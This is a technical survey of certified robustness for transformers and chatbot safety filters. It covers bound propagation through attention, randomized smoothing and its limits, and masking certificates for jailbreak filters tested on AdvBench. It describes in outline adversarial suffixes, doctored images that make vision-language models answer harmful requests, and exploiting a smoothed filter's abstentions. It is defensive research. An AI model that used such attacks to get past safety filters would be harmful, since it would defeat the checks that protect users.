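Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2021 that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are unbounded. In a small example, the tokens are the numbers 0, 100 and −100, and every query, key and value equals the token itself. The first token's scores are all zero, so it gives equal weight to all three values and its output is 0. If the first token changes to 0.1, its scores become 0.01, 10 and −10, almost all the weight goes to the second token, and the output jumps to nearly 100, which is nearly 1,000 times the change in the input. If the other tokens are 1,000 and −1,000, a change of 0.01 moves the output by nearly 1,000, a magnification of nearly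 100,000.

Real inputs are bounded, since a vocabulary contains finitely many tokens. In the example, if the other two tokens are R and −R, the output's slope at zero is (1 + 2R²)/3. Even with R = 10, the slope is 67, and raising it to the tenth power for ten layers gives about 2 × 10¹⁸. A certificate based on such a constant would be valid but would cover almost no change to the input. Kim and colleagues also showed that attention has a finite constant if it scores tokens by the distance between them, with one shared matrix for queries and keys, but this is a different model that a developer would have to train from scratch.

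### Experiments on small transformers

Shi and colleagues verified models with one to three layers that classify the sentiment of reviews. The models had four attention heads (sets of attention calculations run in parallel) and represented each token as a vector of 256 numbers, with 512 in the feed-forward part. The perturbation set was a ball around the embedding of one word, in sentences of at most 32 tokens. The table gives average ℓ2 radii for ten correctly classified Yelp reviews, next to the distance to the nearest word that flips the label.

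| Layers | Accuracy | Certified radius, interval bounds | Certified radius, linear bounds | Distance to nearest label-flipping word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.5% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 91.5% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 91.6% | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |

With interval bounds, each extra layer shrinks the radius by a factor of several hundred or more. The linear bounds are far better, but the share of the distance they cover still falls from 48% with one layer to 7% with three. The true radius could be anywhere between the last two columns, because a point in the ball that corresponds to no word might flip the label at a smaller distance. On SST, a film-review dataset, the linear bounds covered more of the distance for the three-layer model, at 29%. Allowing two words to change, in sentences of at most 16 tokens, roughly halved the radius for the three-layer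 models on both datasets.

Transformers are also slow to bound because each position's output depends on every position's input, so a fully backward pass has to track every pair of positions. Shi and colleagues carried the bounds forwards through attention and backwards through everything else. On a smaller model, this took about 26 seconds per review and gave almost the same radii as the fully backward method, which took about 140 seconds. The saving depends on only a few positions changing. Shi and colleagues left out BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, because it was too hard to verify tightly.

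A year later, *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) reported average radii 28 times larger than the previous best. Its verifier, DeepT, uses zonotopes, which represent every uncertain number as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms. If one number is 3 + e and another is 2 − e, their sum is 5 whatever e is. According to Wei and colleagues, DeepT also computes softmax from differences between scores and requires the weights to sum to 1, a constraint that Shi and colleagues had not used.

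Wei and colleagues studied softmax alone. Earlier verifiers bounded each step of softmax linearly and then combined the bounds, so the errors accumulated. Wei and colleagues instead derived a curved bound for the whole function and then took a tangent plane to it. In tests on synthetic scores, the older upper bound was sometimes more than ten times looser than a constant bound.

For a medium-sized attention network classifying images of handwritten digits, the new bounds raised the share of images certified against changes of 4/256 per pixel from 60.0% to 84.6%. They made little difference for a sentiment classifier with 74% accuracy on unaltered reviews. At the smallest radius, the old and new bounds both certified 68.8% of reviews, and at the largest, the new bounds raised the share from 26.4% to 28.2%. Larger digit networks were also harder to certify. At 5/256, the best of the new bounds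 certified 81.2% of images for the small network, 71.6% for the medium one and 41.2% for the large one, although the large network was the most accurate on unaltered images.

In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (May 2026), Liu, Zhang and Zhao returned to the product of queries and keys. Shi and colleagues' upper plane has a counterpart that is tight where the first is loose. In the earlier example, the first plane is 7 + x and the second is 7 − 3x, with maximums of 8 and 10. Averaging them with weights of 3/4 and 1/4 gives a constant bound of 7, lower than either maximum. The best weights differ from product to product. Finding them is the same problem as choosing the slope under a ReLU, so Liu and colleagues could reuse existing methods. One version of their method picks a plane by a simple rule, and the other searches for good weights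 by gradient descent.

The tests covered models with one, two, three and six layers and a width of 512, as well as TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. The perturbation set was again a ball around one word, but in ℓ1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates). The search increased the certified radius by up to 3.6 times for the six-layer models and up to about 2.7 times for TinyBERT, but only a little for one-layer models. For the six-layer SST model, finding the radius took an average of 11 seconds with Shi and colleagues' method, 13 seconds with the rule-based version and 974 seconds with the search.

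These gains are modest compared with the loss from adding layers. In Shi and colleagues' Yelp experiments, the average ℓ1 radius fell by a factor of 6.4 between one layer and three, more than the search recovered even in its best case. Liu and colleagues used Shi and colleagues' method as their baseline rather than DeepT, so it is unclear whether they improve on the best results of 2021. In a smaller test at a fixed radius, their planes raised the lower bound on the correct class's lead by about 0.5% on average. Wei and colleagues' softmax bounds raised it by 1.2%, and the two together raised it by 1.6%, so no single operation seems to account for most of the looseness.

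### Certificates for synonyms

A ball around an embedding may contain few or no real words, a limitation Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their own experiments. Lists of allowed word substitutes give a more meaningful perturbation set. Shi and colleagues mention two 2019 papers, by Jia and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, that used interval bounds to train networks to be robust to such substitutions.

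To certify a sentence against word substitutions, a verifier can compute the smallest box that contains the embeddings of a word and all its substitutes. If "good", "great" and "fine" have the embeddings (2, 1), (3, 2) and (1, 0.5), the box runs from 1 to 3 in the first coordinate and from 0.5 to 2 in the second. The verifier does this for every word and passes all the boxes through the network together using interval bounds. A 20-word sentence with three choices per word has about 3.5 billion versions, and a single pass covers them all. But the box also contains points that match no word, such as (3, 0.5), and certification may fail because of these points even when every real version is safe.

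The 2019 papers trained convolutional networks and LSTMs, older and simpler designs than transformers. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that plain intervals would be hard to extend to transformers, though the transformers they tested had not had certified training, which makes intervals tighter. Bonaert and colleagues later certified transformers on long sequences in which any word could change to any of its synonyms. They had a high success rate on sequences where checking every version would have taken 100 to 1,000 times longer.

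Synonym lists exclude most of the changes a jailbreak makes to a prompt. An adversarial suffix can add any tokens. To cover a 20-token suffix with boxes, the verifier would need 20 of them, each containing the embeddings of the entire vocabulary. The bounds would be extremely loose from the first layer onwards.

### Computing time and looseness

Going by their stated dimensions, the six-layer models of Liu and colleagues have about 9.4 million parameters outside their embedding tables. This is more than a hundred times as many as the transformers in the verification competition have, but still small compared with large language models. The smallest Llama 2 has 32 layers and about 700 times as many parameters as Liu's models. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 126 layers and 405 billion parameters, about 43,000 times as many as Liu's models. Developers of the leading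 closed models do not usually publish their layer and parameter counts.

Computing time accounts for part of this gap. On SST, going from one layer to six increased the running time of Shi and colleagues' method about 190-fold, roughly the cube of the increase in depth. At that rate, a 32-layer model of the same width would take about half an hour. Wider models also need more memory. If one token at the start of a 1,000-token prompt is altered, the linear bounds for one layer's outputs would take up about 134 gigabytes at a width of 4,096, the width of the smallest Llama 2. For 20 altered tokens, they would take up nearly 2.7 terabytes. A well-funded laboratory could probably still meet these requirements.

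However, the resulting bounds would almost certainly be too loose to certify anything. In the example with q and k, the mixed plane gives an upper bound of 7, while the true maximum is 6.25. No plane gives a tighter bound, because every plane that lies above the product for all q in [2, 4] and k in [1, 3] is at least 7 at the centre. Once the verifier has found the best planes, spending more time on the same relaxation does not tighten the bounds.

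Splitting the problem into cases tightens the bound. If the verifier treats negative and positive x separately, the bound falls to 6.5, and further splits bring it as close to 6.25 as desired. But x is a single number, while one word's embedding in Shi and colleagues' models has 256 numbers. Splitting could in principle remove the looseness there too, but splitting the range of each number just once would produce 2²⁵⁶ cases, or about 10⁷⁷, which is more than anyone will ever be able to compute.

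*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows how quickly bounds can become too loose to certify anything, even in a small model. In a synthetic transformer with four layers and vectors of 32 numbers, it propagated sets of possible values layer by layer. With a radius of 0.005, the certification rate fell to 12.5% at the third layer and zero at the fourth. With a radius of 0.01, it was already zero at the third. The paper restores certification by approximating all the preceding layers with a single linear map, but it estimates the map's error from 30 sampled points. A sample can miss the largest error, so this is not a proof unless something else bounds the error.

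Certified training makes image classifiers easier to bound and might do the same for transformers, but it cannot produce a certificate for an existing language model.

### Text that a model generates

All the text models in these experiments take a sentence as input and output one label. A chatbot generates its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next.

In the simplest case, the model always picks the token with the highest score. If the verifier can show that the first token stays the same for every prompt in the perturbation set, the only uncertainty at the next step is still in the prompt, so it can repeat the proof for the second token, and so on. With a vocabulary of 30,000, each step requires showing that the chosen token scores higher than the other 29,999 for every prompt in the set, whereas certifying a binary sentiment label takes a single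 comparison.

If two tokens are possible at some step, the verifier can follow both continuations, but two possibilities at each of 100 steps would give 2¹⁰⁰ different answers. It could instead put both tokens in one box, but their embeddings may be far apart, so the uncertainty would grow from a small ball to a region spanning the distance between unrelated words. Chatbots also commonly sample tokens according to their probabilities, in which case a certificate would have to bound the total probability of all unacceptable answers.

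A useful proof would show that no prompt in the set leads to a harmful answer. Proving that the answer stays word for word the same would be the wrong goal for most prompts, since two differently worded refusals can be equally safe. A second network could classify answers as harmful or safe in place of a formal definition of harm, but the verifier would then have to bound that network too, for every answer the first one might give.

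## Randomized smoothing and its limits in high dimension

Randomized smoothing avoids the loose bounds of bound propagation by ignoring the model's layers. The verifier counts the model's answers to many noisy copies of an input and uses the counts to calculate how far the input could move before the majority answer might change. The certificate covers the smoothed model, which outputs the majority answer, but not the base model.

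Researchers first proposed such voting without proof. Lecuyer and colleagues then derived a guarantee from inequalities used in differential privacy, and others improved on it. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that the vote shares alone can justify for Gaussian noise.

### The theorem and its proof

Each noisy copy adds an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ to every number in the input. The clean probability p_A is the probability that the base model gives the right answer on such a copy. If p_A is above 1/2, the smoothed model gives the same answer for every change whose ℓ2 length is below

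R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A clean probability of 0.5 gives a radius of zero, 0.9 gives 1.28σ, 0.99 gives 2.33σ and 0.999 gives 3.09σ.

This one-sided formula treats all wrong answers as votes for a single rival. If the strongest rival gets a share p_B, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). With 60% of votes for the right class and 10% for the runner-up, this radius is 0.77σ, while the one-sided formula gives 0.25σ. Cohen and colleagues still used the one-sided version in their experiments because it is simpler to estimate. The two formulas agree for a safety filter with two labels.

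The proof of the theorem considers a change δ of length r. Adding δ to the input x shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The proof uses only the fact that the base model answers correctly on a share p_A of the original cloud, so it must assume that the wrong answers lie where they most reduce the share of correct answers after the shift.

The damage at a point z depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the density of the moved cloud at z divided by the density of the original cloud. For Gaussian noise the ratio is

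exp((δᵀ(z − x) − r²/2) / σ²),

so it depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. A wrong answer at a point with a ratio of 3 counts three times as much after the move as before. Suppose some wrong answers lie at points with a low ratio while the model answers correctly at points with a higher one. Swapping equal shares of the two would then leave p_A unchanged and make the moved cloud worse. No such swap remains once the wrong answers fill everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The worst base model is therefore a linear classifier, with its wrong answers in a half-space. This is an application of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics.

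A share p_A of the original cloud lies on the near side of the boundary, so the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from x. Moving the input a distance r toward the boundary lowers the share of correct votes to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). This share is above 1/2 exactly when r is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which matches the theorem. For example, with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the boundary is 1.16 away, and a change of length 1 leaves at least 63% of the votes correct.

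The linear classifier from the beginning, whose true radius is 2.4, shows that the bound can be exact. With σ = 1 the clean probability is Φ(2.4), or about 0.992, and with σ = 2 it is Φ(1.2), or about 0.885. Both give a certified radius of 2.4. For a neural network the true radius may be larger, but nobody can prove a larger one from p_A alone.

The proof doesn't depend on the base model's layers, weights or number of parameters, and it holds even if the model gives random answers, as chatbots do. A model with a trillion parameters gets the same radius as a small one with the same p_A, so size matters only because it affects accuracy on noisy inputs and the compute each query takes. Chen and colleagues show that the same argument also works for noise that masks or replaces tokens.

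### How the number of samples caps the radius

The theorem requires p_A, which sampling can only estimate. Cohen and colleagues classify 100 noisy copies of the input to identify the likely top class, then another 100,000 to compute a lower confidence bound on p_A. This bound replaces p_A in the formula and has a failure probability α of 0.001.

If all n votes are right, the lower bound on p_A is only α^(1/n), because a smaller p_A would give n right votes in a row with probability below α. No input can therefore get a radius above σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For α = 0.001 this gives the following limits.

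| Samples, all votes right | Lower bound on p_A | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5012 | 0.003σ |
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

With ten samples, the certified radius is close to zero, and beyond 1,000 samples each tenfold increase adds less to it than the one before. Certifying a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million samples. These limits apply even to a model that gives the same answer to every input and so is perfectly robust. If the base model is wrong on 1% of noisy copies of an input, the radius cannot exceed 2.33σ, however many samples the verifier draws.

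Raising the confidence of a certificate takes far less computation than enlarging its radius. With 100,000 samples, lowering the failure probability from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 reduces the largest certifiable radius only from 3.81σ to 3.68σ.

Prediction with a smoothed model takes fewer samples than certification. Cohen and colleagues classified an ImageNet photograph in 0.15 seconds using 100 samples, whereas certifying one took 110 seconds on a consumer graphics card. The procedure abstained when the vote was too close to decide, which happened for 12% of images with 100 samples and 1% with 10,000.

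An attacker can exploit the classifier's ability to abstain. The theorem guarantees that the right answer keeps a majority inside the certified radius, but near the edge that majority may be only 50.1%, so a finite sample will often be inconclusive and the classifier will abstain. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the majority stays well above 50%. A safety filter could also treat any prompt it abstains on as harmful, but it would then block some safe prompts.

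### Results on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard network of about 25 million parameters, to produce the first table of large certified radii for full-size ImageNet photographs. They tested 500 images.

| ℓ2 radius | σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 44% | 12% |

More noise allows larger certified radii but obscures more of the image. With σ = 0.25, the number of samples caps the radius at 0.95, so certifying a radius of 1 requires more noise. The paper lists 19% certified accuracy at radius 2 with σ = 0.5. This looks like an error, because the cap for that σ is 1.9, and the figure probably belongs to σ = 1.

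These 2019 results still compare well with deterministic certificates. At radius 1, smoothing certified 37% of ImageNet images, while LipNeXt certified 22.4% in 2026 with a far larger network. However, LipNeXt's certificates hold with certainty and each need one run of the network, compared with 100,000 for smoothing.

p_A is high only if the base model recognises noisy images, which differ greatly from the photographs in ordinary training sets. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base model on noisy images. Such training is impractical for a large model that someone else has already trained.

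Denoised smoothing puts a second network in front of the classifier to remove the noise. Delattre and Cao describe the version by Carlini and colleagues, which combines an off-the-shelf diffusion model (a network trained to turn noise into images) with an off-the-shelf classifier. The diffusion model cleans up each noisy copy, and the classifier's label for the result counts as one vote. The theorem holds for any base model, including the two networks combined. If the diffusion model removes the noise badly, p_A falls and the radius shrinks, but the certificate stays valid.

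Carlini and colleagues certified 71% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, up from 49% in 2019, without retraining the networks they used. Delattre and Cao's 2025 tutorial still presented randomized smoothing as the state of the art for ImageNet, with radii up to about 3, compared with about 0.5 for deterministic Lipschitz methods.

### Many small changes at once

An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 can't be compared directly with the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 that is common in experiments, because the two distances measure changes to the input differently. If an attacker changes each of d input numbers by e, the ℓ∞ distance is e and the ℓ2 distance is e√d. For a standard 224×224 ImageNet photograph, √d is about 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.5/388, or about 0.33/255.

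This ℓ∞ radius is a third of one brightness step. Image files normally store only whole steps, so the ℓ∞ ball contains no other image that such a file could hold. Covering changes of 8/255 to every pixel would require an ℓ2 radius of about 12.2. With 100,000 samples, that radius requires a σ of at least 3.2, so the noise would have a standard deviation more than three times the whole range from black to white.

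The same conversion works for other ℓp distances, which raise each coordinate's change to the power p, add up the results and take the p-th root. A larger p gives more weight to the largest single change. For p above 2, an ℓ2 certificate of radius R yields an ℓp certificate of radius

R · d^(1/p − 1/2).

For p = 4 on the same image, the factor is about 1/20. As p grows towards infinity, it approaches 1/√d.

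### Other kinds of noise

The conversion might be wasteful, and Cohen and colleagues suspected that noise of a different shape would give good certificates for other distances. Three papers from 2020 show that changing the noise helps little for ℓp distances with p above 2.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers noise that is independent and identically distributed across the input's numbers. Its proof uses a base model whose output depends only on the sum of those numbers. Independent noise largely cancels out when summed, so the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d, while an attacker who raises every number by e raises the sum by ed. On a 224×224 colour image with σ = 0.5, that standard deviation is about 194, while brightening every colour value by a single step raises the sum by about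 590. No sensible image classifier works this way, but a verifier given only p_A cannot rule it out.

The resulting limit on the ℓp radius shrinks at the same rate as the Gaussian certificate. With p_A = 0.99 and two classes, no independent noise with the same σ can certify more than about three times the Gaussian radius. Some noise shapes do much worse, such as noise spread evenly over a cube, for which the largest possible ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/d.

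In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) show that to certify a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every base model, the variance of the noise must grow in proportion to the input dimension d for at least 99% of the pixels. Pixel values have a fixed range, so in a large enough image the noise overwhelms the image content. They conclude that certifying an ℓ2 radius and dividing it by √d is close to the best that smoothing can do for ℓ∞ robustness.

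*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gives the most general result. When p is above 2, a method that uses only the label probabilities cannot certify useful accuracy beyond an ℓp radius of order d^(1/p − 1/2). This limit holds for every noise distribution, including distributions that change from one input to the next.

For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, the upper limit on the ℓ2 radius stays near 5σ in every dimension d. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes this limit with a factor of 5/√d and infers that the radius shrinks as d grows. That does not follow here, because the factor multiplies the typical length of the noise vector, which is about σ√d.

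Higher resolution does not necessarily hurt. Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger version of the same image can tolerate more noise. A 224×224 image has 16 pixels for each one in a 56×56 image. Averaging 16 pixels reduces independent noise by a factor of four, so σ can be four times as large before the same amount of detail disappears. This offsets the factor of four lost to the extra pixels when converting the radius to ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ radius shrinks only if σ grows by less than this, but it is already tiny for photographs of ordinary size.

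The barrier also does not apply to ℓp distances with p ≤ 2, including ℓ0, for which suitable discrete noise exists. For text, the limits come from how much of a prompt's meaning remains after noise is added.

### What more information about the model can do

All three impossibility results assume that the verifier uses only the vote shares. A verifier that uses more information can rule out some of the worst-case base models.

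The votes contain some of this information. Besides p_A, the verifier can estimate how fast p_A changes as the input moves, by checking whether the wrong votes tend to lie in one direction. For the worst-case half-space, this slope is as steep as p_A allows. If p_A is 0.99 and the slope is exactly zero, the wrong votes can't all lie on one side. The most harmful remaining arrangement puts 0.5% of the votes on each of two opposite sides, so the boundary is 2.58σ away, compared with 2.33σ for the half-space.

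That is a gain of 11% if the slope is known exactly, but in practice the verifier would also have to allow for sampling error in the slope. The ℓ∞ radius becomes 2.58σ/√d, which still shrinks as d grows because the two groups of wrong votes can lie in the directions in which all the input's numbers rise or fall together.

A Lipschitz bound on the base model can help much more. Suppose the base model outputs a score between 0 and 1 that provably changes by at most 0.2 per unit of ℓ2 distance. The smoothed score then has the same bound. If it starts at 0.99, it stays above 1/2 for all changes shorter than 0.49/0.2 = 2.45, while smoothing alone with σ = 0.5 certifies a radius of 1.16. A bound on the change per unit of ℓ∞ distance would give an ℓ∞ radius with no √d factor.

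But proving the Lipschitz bound requires analysing the layers, which runs into the same problem with attention as before. A verifier that depends on such bounds loses the main advantage of smoothing, which is that it works with models of any size and design. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest that Lipschitz information could tighten their certificates, but they do not test this.

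Another approach reduces the dimension. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) removes features that matter little in the data but attackers can exploit, then adds the noise in a low-dimensional space. This suits images, whose neighbouring pixels are highly correlated, but it changes the classifier by discarding part of its input.

### Vision-language models

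Many chatbots now accept images, and a doctored image can get a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse, even if the image is unrelated to the request. Gaussian smoothing applies directly to the image part of the prompt because pixel values can change by small amounts.

One difficulty remains: the model writes text, and two noisy copies of an image rarely produce the same sentence. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a second language model, the oracle, to label each answer harmful or harmless. The vision-language model and the oracle together form a classifier with two labels. If most answers to noisy copies of an image are harmless, the theorem gives a radius within which the image can change and most answers will still be harmless.

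This avoids having to follow a growing answer through the network token by token, but it guarantees only that a majority of answers are harmless. Suppose the clean probability of a harmless answer is 0.99. If the image is changed by half the certified radius, up to about 12% of answers could be harmful, and a user who receives one answer to one noisy copy could get a harmful one. Seferis and colleagues acknowledge that, in this setting, the smoothed system outputs a verdict instead of the text the original model would produce.

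The oracle can also make mistakes. If it mislabels harmful and harmless answers at the same rate ε, and p is the true share of harmless answers, it will label a share q = ε + p(1 − 2ε) harmless. Whenever q is above 1/2 and ε is below 1/2, p is at least q. Seferis and colleagues conclude that the verifier can safely use q in place of p without knowing ε.

This conclusion depends on the equal error rates. Suppose 60% of the answers are harmless and the oracle labels every answer harmless. Its overall error rate is only 40%, but q is 100% and p is 60%. A real oracle may well miss harmful answers more often than it flags harmless ones, and the certificate then covers only the oracle's labels.

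Seferis and colleagues tested LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, with Gemma 2 as the oracle and σ = 0.5. They used harmful requests from earlier work on adversarial images and kept the text of each request fixed. For at least one request, the model gave mostly harmful answers even without an attack, so there was nothing to certify. A few samples are enough to detect such cases.

They also claim that two to three orders of magnitude fewer samples suffice with minimal loss. Their approximation for the average share of the ideal radius that n samples can certify is

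1 − 1.64 z/√n,

where z is about 3.29 for a failure probability of 0.001. This gives 95% of the ideal radius for 10,000 samples, 83% for 1,000 and 46% for 100. The measurements agree with it fairly well. With 100 samples, the average radius was about half of what 10,000 samples certified, and certified accuracy was about 15% lower.

Halving the radius is hard to call a minimal loss. The caps set by sample size support this, since a unanimous vote certifies a radius of 3.20σ with 10,000 samples but 1.50σ with 100. Going from 10,000 samples to 1,000 is a better tradeoff, because by the formula it reduces the radius by only about an eighth.

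Using fewer samples makes certification faster. On four data-centre GPUs, 100 samples took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38. The time barely changed up to about 50 samples because the GPUs processed the samples in parallel. Seferis and colleagues note that a commercial service may not see this benefit, since it already fills its GPUs with other users' requests.

Even with 10,000 samples, the radius cannot exceed 1.6 at this noise level. On a 224×224 image, a radius of 1.6 covers a change of about one brightness step to every colour value. The certificate does not cover changes to the text, and Seferis and colleagues consider it an open problem how to choose a suitable noise distribution for prompts.

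### Images and text together

Some prompts are harmful only through the combination of image and text. For example, a caption that is innocent under one photograph can be hateful under another. An attacker can also alter both at once, and separate certificates for the image and the text do not guarantee robustness to the combined change. The image change might use up most of the margin between the smoothed score and the threshold, and the text change the rest.

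Delattre and colleagues extend the likelihood-ratio argument to attacks that change both the image and the text. Their procedure adds Gaussian noise to the image and randomly replaces tokens in the text. Because the two kinds of noise are independent, the likelihood ratio of a noisy pair is the product of the text and image ratios. The worst-case base model is wrong on the pairs with the highest ratios. The verifier finds the cut-off below which pairs make up a share p_A of the noisy copies of the original input, then computes what share of the noisy copies of the attacked input falls below it.

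The image noise also simplifies the mathematics. Text noise alone produces a limited number of distinct ratios, so many noisy prompts tie and the cut-off may fall within a tie. Adding continuous Gaussian noise to the image breaks the ties, so a simple numerical search can find the exact cut-off.

The experiment tested the method on LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter for images with text, using 400 memes that the filter labelled unsafe only when it saw the picture and caption together. The attacker could alter the image and append tokens to the caption. The averages below are for the 100 memes on which at least one method certified something.

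| Method | Average certified image radius (ℓ2) | Average certified suffix length |
|---|---|---|
| Image smoothing only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text smoothing only | 0 | 3.26 tokens |
| Hybrid, with one appended token for the image radius | 3.76 | 3.07 tokens |

Joint protection therefore reduced each radius only slightly. But when the attacker could append three tokens and change the image by 0.5, the method certified only 38% of the memes, and with five or more tokens it certified almost none. When the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the text, the method certified an average of 0.33 token changes, compared with 1.02 for text smoothing alone.

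The image radii look much larger than those of Cohen and colleagues, but the comparison is misleading. The smoothed filter does not take a majority vote. It labels a prompt unsafe if the probability of an unsafe vote exceeds τ = 0.000046, or about one in 22,000. The Gaussian certificate for a general threshold is

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)),

and this τ adds 3.9σ to the radius. With σ = 1, an image on which only half the votes are unsafe gets a radius of 3.9, while majority voting would give it zero.

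The low threshold makes the filter more likely to block safe prompts. To show with 99% confidence that a prompt's probability of an unsafe vote is below τ, the filter would need about 100,000 noisy copies with no unsafe votes. The certified radii therefore mean little without the rate at which the filter blocks safe prompts.

On an H100, a data-centre GPU, certifying one meme with 10,000 samples took about 156 seconds for the image alone and 500 seconds with the hybrid method. Running LLaVA-Guard took nearly all of this time, and the additional calculations took less than a second. A faster version took 44 seconds but reduced the average image radius from 2.07 to 1.55 and the average text budget from 1.48 to 1.23 tokens.

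## Randomized smoothing over tokens

Smoothing a text model requires hiding, replacing or deleting whole tokens at random, because Gaussian noise cannot be added to tokens. As with images, the proof assumes the worst base model that fits the clean probability p_A. This assumption weakens the guarantee more for text, because the noisy copies of two different prompts have far less in common than those of two similar images.

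### The masking certificate

Chen and colleagues certify a safety filter that receives a randomly masked version of each prompt. Their smoothing kernel replaces each token with a mask symbol with probability β, independently of the others. A second model, the purifier, fills in the masks, and the filter labels the result harmful or safe. The smoothed score is the probability of the label "harmful". It is p_A for the unattacked prompt and must stay above the threshold τ after an attack.

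Suppose an attacker replaces d tokens. With probability β^d, the masks cover all d changed positions. The masked copies of the original and attacked prompts are then identical, so the filter treats both the same. In every other copy of the original, at least one of the tokens the attacker replaced is still visible. Masking the attacked prompt cannot produce such a copy, so the filter's answers on it provide no evidence about the attacked prompt.

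These uninformative copies make up a share 1 − β^d of all copies of the original. In the worst case the filter flags every one of them, and only the rest of p_A comes from copies that the two prompts share. The attacked score is therefore at least

p_A − (1 − β^d),

or zero if this is negative. Nobody can prove a better bound from p_A alone, because some filters attain it. One example is a filter that flags a prompt only when it can see one of the original tokens at the changed positions.

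Chen and colleagues derive the bound by solving a knapsack problem. Each noisy copy is an item whose weight is its probability under the original prompt, and the knapsack has capacity p_A. The worst-case filter packs the copies with the lowest likelihood ratio first, as in the Gaussian proof. This procedure works for any kernel, and for Gaussian noise it gives the same radius as Cohen and colleagues' theorem.

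The table works out the masking bound for the main settings of the paper, β = 0.1 and τ = 0.000046.

| Changed tokens | Share of copies common to both prompts | Clean probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.900046 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.990046 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.999046 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.999946 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | impossible |

A prompt with p_A = 0.951 has a certified radius of one token. After one change, its score is at least 0.951 − 0.9 = 0.051, which is far above τ, but after two changes the lower bound is 0.951 − 0.99, which is negative. Even if the filter flags every noisy copy, the certified radius is only four tokens, because with five changes the probability of a shared copy falls below τ. A prompt with p_A = 0.9 gets no positive radius here, whereas an image with a clean probability of 0.6 does under Gaussian noise and majority voting.

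### A threshold of one in 22,000

Majority voting would set τ at 0.5, and the masking certificate would then be useless at this noise level. Changing one token leaves only a tenth of the copies in common, so no proof can guarantee an attacked score above 0.1. Chen and colleagues recomputed their radii for several thresholds, using 50 harmful prompts and three filters. The average clean probability was 0.951. The average radius was 1.64 tokens at τ = 0.000046, 1.15 at 0.001 and 0.89 at 0.01. At 0.1 and 0.5 it was zero. (The average of 1.64 exceeds the single token that p_A = 0.951 certifies because some prompts have a much higher p_A than others.)

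Chen and colleagues chose the threshold τ by testing the filter on harmless questions from MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chat prompts. They drew 100,000 noisy copies of each question, the number needed to support a threshold this low if the filter flags none of them. The filter is also instructed to label unclear requests safe, which helps avoid false alarms. But the researchers used the same questions to choose the threshold and to check it, and they acknowledge that this does not establish a false-positive rate of zero for harmless prompts in general.

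A low threshold also weakens the guarantee in practice. The defence makes one noisy copy of each prompt and acts on the filter's label for that copy. If p_A is 1 and an attacker changes two tokens, the copy is guaranteed only at least a 1% chance of being labelled "harmful". To act on the smoothed score instead, an operator would have to run the filter on many copies and block the prompt if any were flagged. For a prompt whose score is just above τ, a 99% chance of catching it takes about 100,000 copies. With that many copies, the filter would also block about 10% of harmless prompts that have a true score of one in a million.

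### Certified radii on AdvBench

Chen and colleagues ran the certification experiments on 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of about 500 harmful requests. For each one, they drew a million noisy copies and computed a lower bound on p_A with 99% confidence. This confidence applies to each prompt separately, so the expected number of certificates that rest on an overestimate of p_A is at most 0.5 out of 50. The filters are general chat models instructed to answer only "safe" or "unsafe", and the purifier is a diffusion model for text. Besides masking, they tested the uniform kernel, which replaces a token with a different token chosen at random from the vocabulary.

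| Filter | Average radius, masking | Average radius, random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Annotated semantic limit | 2.12 | 2.12 |

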